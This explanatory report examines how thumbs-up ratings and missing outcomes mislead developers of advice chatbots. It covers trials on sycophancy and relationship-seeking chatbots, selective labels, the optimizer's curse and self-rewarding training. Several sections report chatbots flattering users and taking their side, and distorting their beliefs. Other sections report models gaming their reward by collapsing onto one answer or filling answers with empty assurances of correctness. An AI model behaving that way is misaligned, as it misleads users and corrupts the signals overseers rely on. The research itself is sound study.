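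These figures describe what could go wrong, because the researchers could not see what happened to people afterwards. They found signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both rates are probably too low, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

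The finding that such conversations received more approval than average comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. It held for moderate or severe cases of all three kinds, but the results differed when there were signs that the distortion had really occurred:

| Kind of distortion | Approval when it could occur | Approval when it seemed to have occurred |
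|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In the last column, the drop in approval after people experience the consequences is partly a result of how cases were identified. The system often recognized a distorted value judgement or action because the user expressed regret, and people who say "you made me do stupid things" rarely press thumbs-up. Someone who sent a message that Claude had written and was happy with the result would not have counted as a case. The first row is more informative. People who came to believe in a conspiracy against them, and sometimes ended relationships or lost money as a result, mostly kept believing in it and approving of the conversation. Their ratings would mislead even a developer who had waited for the consequences.

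The ratings have other limits. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was especially good or bad. Each rating also covers an entire conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The study can therefore show that people often approve of conversations that look risky, but not that they approve because of the risky part.

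In the rated sample, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. The problem may have been growing, but the share could also rise if chatbots made fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If better models reduce the complaints to 200, the risky share rises from 1% to 1.4%, even though the number of risky conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation and several others, such as users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, but do not choose between them.

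### What happens to people after the conversation

Researchers can use randomized trials to answer some of the questions that they can't answer from records of conversations. They randomly assign people to chatbots and follow everyone for the same length of time, including those who would never have returned to complain or say thanks.

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the people who received personal advice followed suggestions from their conversation, compared with 59.5% of those who only talked about hobbies. The advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but not at follow-up. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large average benefit from personal advice.

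People were not much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it concerned a serious problem or would have had major consequences. This is self-reported, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had changed jobs or spoken to their partner. They also filtered the chatbot's messages for harmful advice, which 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen.

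The trial randomized who received personal advice, so it can show the average effect of receiving it. It didn't randomize who followed the advice, and people ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off talking to nobody. Each person had only one twenty-minute conversation, which is very different from months of daily use.

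The best evidence on longer use is a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and acted interested in the person, as a friend might, and at the other it was cold and formal.

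After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the formal ones more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who compared the two after one conversation, when most training ratings are collected, would have greatly overestimated how much people would continue to enjoy the relationship-seeking style.

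People also became attached to the relationship-seeking versions even as they enjoyed them less. They reported more sadness at the end of conversations and a stronger wish for AI companionship. Across all versions, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced this pattern in one additional person for every 23 who used them. For these users, continued use would be a misleading sign that an assistant was helping.

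After four weeks, people who talked to a friendly chatbot did not differ measurably in emotional health or social life from people who talked to a formal one. The researchers had also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and half to discuss British politics. Those who discussed their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional health of people who discussed politics had improved, while that of people who discussed their feelings had stayed the same. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to talk once or for a month. Emotional conversations may have done no harm but taken up time that people could have spent on something better.

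### Whether knowing the person helps

Letting chatbots know more about their users had little or no effect on well-being in two studies. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o people's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had these details had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, but they did no better than the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues let some of their chatbots remember earlier conversations and found no effect on emotional or social health, or on how much people enjoyed the conversations.

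In a Google DeepMind trial that appeared in September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues compared chatbots that gave people relationship advice over five days. One chatbot remembered previous conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the person. Neither kind of personal knowledge made people feel closer to the chatbot, or changed how much they regretted what they had told it. After the first conversation, people were less inclined to take advice from both of the personalized chatbots. The different instructions those chatbots had received seem a more likely reason than their knowing too much too soon, because the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day.

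The trial measured how people saw the chatbot and how willing they were to take its advice. Its main results don't include well-being, and nobody checked whether the advice improved anyone's relationships. The trial can therefore show that personal knowledge changes some attitudes towards a chatbot, but not whether that knowledge improves the advice.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Advice about relationships affects people who never take part in the conversation. If the woman asks whether her manager has treated her unfairly, the chatbot has only her account, and she is more likely to approve of an answer that takes her side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., Science, 2026) found that leading chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In the experiments, people discussed a conflict with either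 a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

People were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the difference in their attitudes must be due to the chatbots. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and some of them may have apologized the next day anyway. A greater willingness to apologize also doesn't always mean the advice was better, since some people really have been treated badly. But a chatbot that takes nearly everyone's side can't be giving good advice to both people in the same quarrel, even if both give it a thumbs-up.

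Longer use of sycophantic chatbots seems to affect how people feel about those around them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

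The Google DeepMind trial points in a similar direction, though less clearly. After five days, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it is unclear whether this would have happened without one. But the third group, whose chatbot had read their questionnaire, did not become less comfortable asking people, which suggests that the chatbot's design matters.

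When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between styles of chatbot, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, although they didn't think its advice was better. A thumbs-up given for that reason provides a preference model with the same training signal as one given for good advice.

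## How missing outcomes produce overconfidence

Developers who rely on thumbs-ups can become overconfident without being vain or careless, as can doctors and therapists who seldom learn what happened to the people they helped. The evidence that reaches them can make poor judgement look good, and this happens in at least five ways.

| What goes wrong | An example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
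| Confidence grows with practice, but accuracy does not | Therapists who nearly all rate themselves well above average | Written predictions, scored year by year |
| Approval or silence counts as success | A therapist who never hears from clients who dropped out | Following up everyone, including those who left |
| A wrong model of the person makes weak evidence look strong | A robot that treats someone's experiments as settled preferences | Evidence of a different kind, such as a question about how things went |
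| The option that looked best was overestimated | The highest-scoring of a chatbot's many answers | A fresh estimate of the winner |
| Advice helps to bring about what it predicted | The doctor who spread typhoid | Varying the advice at random |

### A success rate of 70%

Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 people, each with a job offer. People accept the 500 offers it recommends and decline the rest. A year later, 350 of those who accepted (70%) are glad they did. That would look like skill even if 65% of the declined offers would have worked out too. In that case, the assistant can barely tell good offers from bad ones, because 67.5% of people would have been glad if everyone had accepted.

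The developers can't see this, because nobody took the rejected offers. If we count a judgement as correct when a recommended offer works out or a rejected one would have failed, the same visible record fits very different levels of skill:

| Share of rejected offers that would have worked out | Correct judgements out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 700 |
| 65% | 525 |
| 80% | 450 |

In the last row, the assistant does worse than a coin.

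In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of this problem. They wanted to explain why people have great confidence in their judgement when research so often finds it poor. In their model, the success rate that someone sees depends on four things:

- how well the person's judgement predicts success
- the *base rate*, which is the share of all options that would succeed
- the *selection ratio*, which is the share of options the person accepts
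- *treatment effects*, which are the effects of acceptance itself, such as the training an employer gives to new staff.

Only the first of these is skill at judging. With a base rate of 67.5%, an assistant that recommended offers at random would have a success rate almost as high as this one's. Treatment effects can also hide judgement that is worse than random. If people try harder to make a recommended job work, and this raises their success rate from 60% to 70%, the assistant has been recommending offers that are worse than average.

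The model also helps explain how confidence can grow with practice. In a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe experiments in which people remembered outcomes as counts, not rates. Working out a rate also requires keeping track of failures. An adviser with 350 successes in the first year will have 3,500 after ten years, even if the rate never changes. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. That would fit the experienced therapists who feel more effective than their junior colleagues, although the model can't show that this is the reason.

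Learning more about a single case can have a similar effect. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Stuart Oskamp found in 1965 that as people read more of a case study, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy widened. A chatbot that asks the woman with the job offer twenty questions may likewise form a more convincing account of her without getting any better at judging what she should do.

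Computer scientists call the problem of the rejected offers *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. A court can't find out whether a defendant would return unless the judge releases them, so researchers can't simply compare a computer's predictions with the judge's. Lenders face the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for everyone who applies.

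When researchers can't find out the missing outcomes, they can ask experts to guess them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from seeing whether they would have recovered. It scores a model against real outcomes where these exist and against the experts' guesses elsewhere. This is better than ignoring patients whose outcomes are unknown, but if the experts share the treating doctors' pessimism, a model with the same bias will score well.

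Another approach is to state how much remains unknown. Of the 1,000 job offers, 350 worked out, 150 did not, and 500 have unknown outcomes. The success rate for all 1,000 must therefore lie between 35% and 85%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the risk of very bad outcomes, and shows which missing outcomes, if learned, would reduce the uncertainty most for a given cost.

### How little a thumbs-up can mean

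Approval and silence are weak evidence when they are almost as common after bad advice as after good. If 60% of people press thumbs-up after good advice and 50% do so after bad advice, a thumbs-up should raise the probability that the advice was good from 50% to only about 55%. A developer who counts every thumbs-up as a success will greatly overestimate the chatbot.

Silence can be even weaker evidence that advice was good. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's advice harms people, and that one in fifty of those harmed complains and nobody else does. If a user doesn't complain, the probability that the advice harmed them falls only from 30% to 29.6%. Similarly, the doctor who hears nothing more from a coughing patient learns little from the silence.

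A developer could contact all users, including those who never came back. But the hobby group in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues showed that even sincere reports of benefit need a comparison group.

### Certainty from a wrong model

An assistant can become almost certain of something false without ignoring any evidence. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that a woman's job suits her, and it uses the rule for imperfect choices with β = 1. Each year she stays multiplies the odds that the job suits her by about 2.7, so after five years the assistant is 99.3% sure. But if she would have stayed out of habit whether or not the job suited her, her staying is no evidence either way, and the assistant should still be at 50%.

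In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, such a mistake could leave an observer with less accurate beliefs than it had before watching anyone. The assistant could learn more by asking the woman how she feels on Sunday evenings, if it can interpret her answer.

### The option that looked best

Even an assistant whose estimates are right on average will overestimate the options it recommends. Suppose a woman has three job offers, and each would be worth 60 to her on a 100-point scale. The assistant's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. It recommends the offer with the highest estimate, which is usually one it overestimated. That estimate is 68.5 on average, which is 8.5 points more than the job would be worth to her.

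Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and gave the figures for three equally good options. The effect is smaller when the options differ in value. If the three offers were worth 50, 60 and 70, spaced one standard deviation apart, the assistant would pick the best one 73% of the time and overestimate its choice by an average of 5.4 points. The 5.4 comes from a correction Smith and Winkler published a year after the paper, and their original figure would have given 2.2.

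More options make the curse worse. With thirty equally good offers, the highest estimate would be about 20 points too high. If developers have a chatbot write many answers and keep the one that a preference model scores highest, that score is likely to be inflated in the same way.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, the highest one still points to the best choice, but it overstates how good that choice will be. If the assistant knows much less about a start-up than about two established firms, its estimate for the start-up will have a larger error and will be the highest too often. The woman may then take a job that is worse than another she could have chosen, and also worse than the assistant predicted.

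The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar options:

adjusted estimate = average + r × (estimate − average)

Here r is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, r is one half, and if the average offer is 60, the assistant should treat an offer estimated at 80 as a 70. If all offers are equally good, r is zero and the assistant should ignore its estimates. To choose r, the assistant has to know how much jobs really differ in value to people, which is hard to learn without seeing outcomes.

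### Advice that makes itself come true

A waiter in a busy restaurant believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip well, perhaps because of the service. Einhorn and Hogarth, who use this example in their 1981 review, suggest that he could test his judgement by giving good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgement is good, the experiment will lose him money, so he may choose not to run it.

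Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe the same problem in hiring. If a manager gives the people who did well on a test the best mentors, the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. The manager also never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies these two problems together mathematically, for decisions such as loans and school admissions. It describes the naive solution as retraining a model only on the people the previous model accepted.

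Self-fulfilling advice may still be good advice. If the woman thrives at the smaller firm because the chatbot's encouragement gave her confidence, the chatbot helped her. But it would be a mistake to conclude that it had recognized the right firm, and to trust it when it tells someone else that no job will suit them.

### Language models that reward their own agreement

Researchers have tested what happens when a language model learns from its own confidence instead of outcomes. They mostly use mathematics problems, because they can hide the correct answers from the model during training and use them afterwards to measure its accuracy. In a common method, the model answers the same question many times, and the training software rewards every answer that matches the most frequent one.

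Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model this way with 32 answers per question. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and at its peak it was roughly twice as accurate on new problems as before training. On the largest set, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the model's agreement with itself jumped. By the end it produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

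*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, it received the full reward.

Its reward had nothing to do with being right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse the training with a formula that, if the model fully adapted to the reward at each step, would amount to

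new odds of the most common answer = old odds × exp(1/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With λ = 1, an answer that the model initially gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three steps, whether it was right or wrong. Real training moves more slowly in the same direction.

This explains why accuracy can rise at first if the most common answer is usually right, since the model learns to give that answer more consistently. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its own certainty as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On a large set of problems, all five self-reward methods they compared eventually made the model worse, and their most stable settings only delayed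 the collapse until about step 1,000.

Most of the harm seems to come from cases in which the model's most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training remained stable when the researchers removed these cases, but they needed the correct answers to identify them. Errors can also spread between problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that a slight shared tendency towards one answer can reinforce itself across many questions, and that larger training sets make the collapse worse.

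A model trained on its own judgments can also learn to write wrong answers that it rates as correct. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a model according to the probability it assigned to its answer being correct. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had started to fill its answers with empty assurances that they were correct, and it rated those answers highly. Adding three other models as judges did not prevent the collapse, because most of the judges also rated such answers highly. Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the questions largely prevented it.

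### Self-training that holds up

Learning from agreement doesn't always lead to collapse. When He and colleagues trained a model on 128 or fewer problems, it stayed stable for all 600 steps. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all of the model's most common answers were wrong, yet it still improved on other problems. It became more consistent in general, which helped wherever its usual answer was right. The researchers think small sets change the model too little to cause collapse.

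Some methods also make the reward harder to earn by repetition. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the training software compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy remained stable in experiments where ordinary majority voting made it fall sharply. Rewarding a model for trying varied answers can also help, but it works better at preventing collapse than at reversing it. In one test in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus that kept a fresh model from collapsing did not restore one that had already collapsed.

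Self-checking is more promising when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target, which can take many attempts, but checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. One model improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80% by judging its own solutions. Self-checking is less promising for advice about leaving a job, because predicting how someone's year will go is hardly easier for the judge than for the adviser.

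All these experiments used fairly small models and mostly questions with a single correct answer. They show that a model can learn confidence instead of accuracy, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots, which developers train with several kinds of reward at once.

### What learning from ratings does to a model's probabilities

A language model first learns to predict text, and this training rewards calibration. If 70% of similar passages continue in a certain way, the best prediction is 70%. Training on people's ratings then shifts those probabilities toward the answers raters prefer. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to answering that the smaller firm is sound and 60% to answering that it is risky, and 70% of raters prefer the reassuring answer. With λ = 0.5, fully optimized training would raise the probability of the reassuring answer to 78%, even though the model has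 learned nothing about the firm.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the original model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Its calibration was much worse after further training, which included learning from human ratings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and GPT-4 is an old model.

A developer can often correct this kind of overconfidence without retraining the model, by adjusting its probabilities to match past results. This works for exam questions because they have answer keys, but for personal advice the developer would first have to find out how often the advice worked.

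### When confidence is too low

Missing outcomes can also make people too pessimistic. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which someone has one bad experience with an option, avoids it, and never discovers that it was better than it seemed. For example, a manager might abandon a new process after a difficult first week.

Selective feedback can produce both errors in the same person. People who see outcomes only for the options they accept tend to underestimate how common success is, perhaps because they assume everything they rejected would have failed. An adviser who made that assumption about the 1,000 job offers would think only 35% of them were good, when 67.5% were, and would also be too confident in choosing between them.

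People are most overconfident on difficult questions, and can be well calibrated or even underconfident on easy ones. In an experiment described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, and people tend to be much too confident on tasks like this. A chatbot that became more hesitant about everything would therefore not necessarily be better calibrated, because it might become less overconfident about career advice but underconfident about arithmetic.

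### What 100 random outcomes can show

Developers don't need to follow every user to discover a large error. Suppose they choose 100 people at random from those who followed a chatbot's recommendations, find out how each of them is doing, and count 70 successes. The standard error of that success rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 61% and 79%. If the chatbot had claimed to be 90% sure each time, the developers could reject the claim, because a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would have less than one chance in a million of doing this badly.

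A check of this size can't answer finer questions. If the developers sorted the 100 cases into ten levels of stated confidence, each level would have about ten cases and a standard error of around 14 points. If recommended offers succeed 70% of the time and rejected ones would succeed 65% of the time, the developers would need about 1,400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As in apple tasting, they would also need to act against their current best guess sometimes, which here means having some people take offers that the chatbot advised against.

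The people who reply also have to be a random sample of those asked. If only 60 of the 100 reply and 48 of them are doing well, the success rate appears to be 80%. The rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on what happened to the other 40. Developers would often learn more by persuading those 40 to answer than by asking another thousand people.

In their self-training experiments, Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to about 174 problems, 1% of their largest set, were enough to show when to stop training before accuracy collapsed. But if developers use the same small check to choose between many versions of a chatbot, they will bring back the optimizer's curse. If thirty versions all succeed 70% of the time and each is checked on its own 100 cases, the highest-scoring one will appear to succeed about 79% of the time. The developers would need to test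 it on new cases to find out how good it really is.
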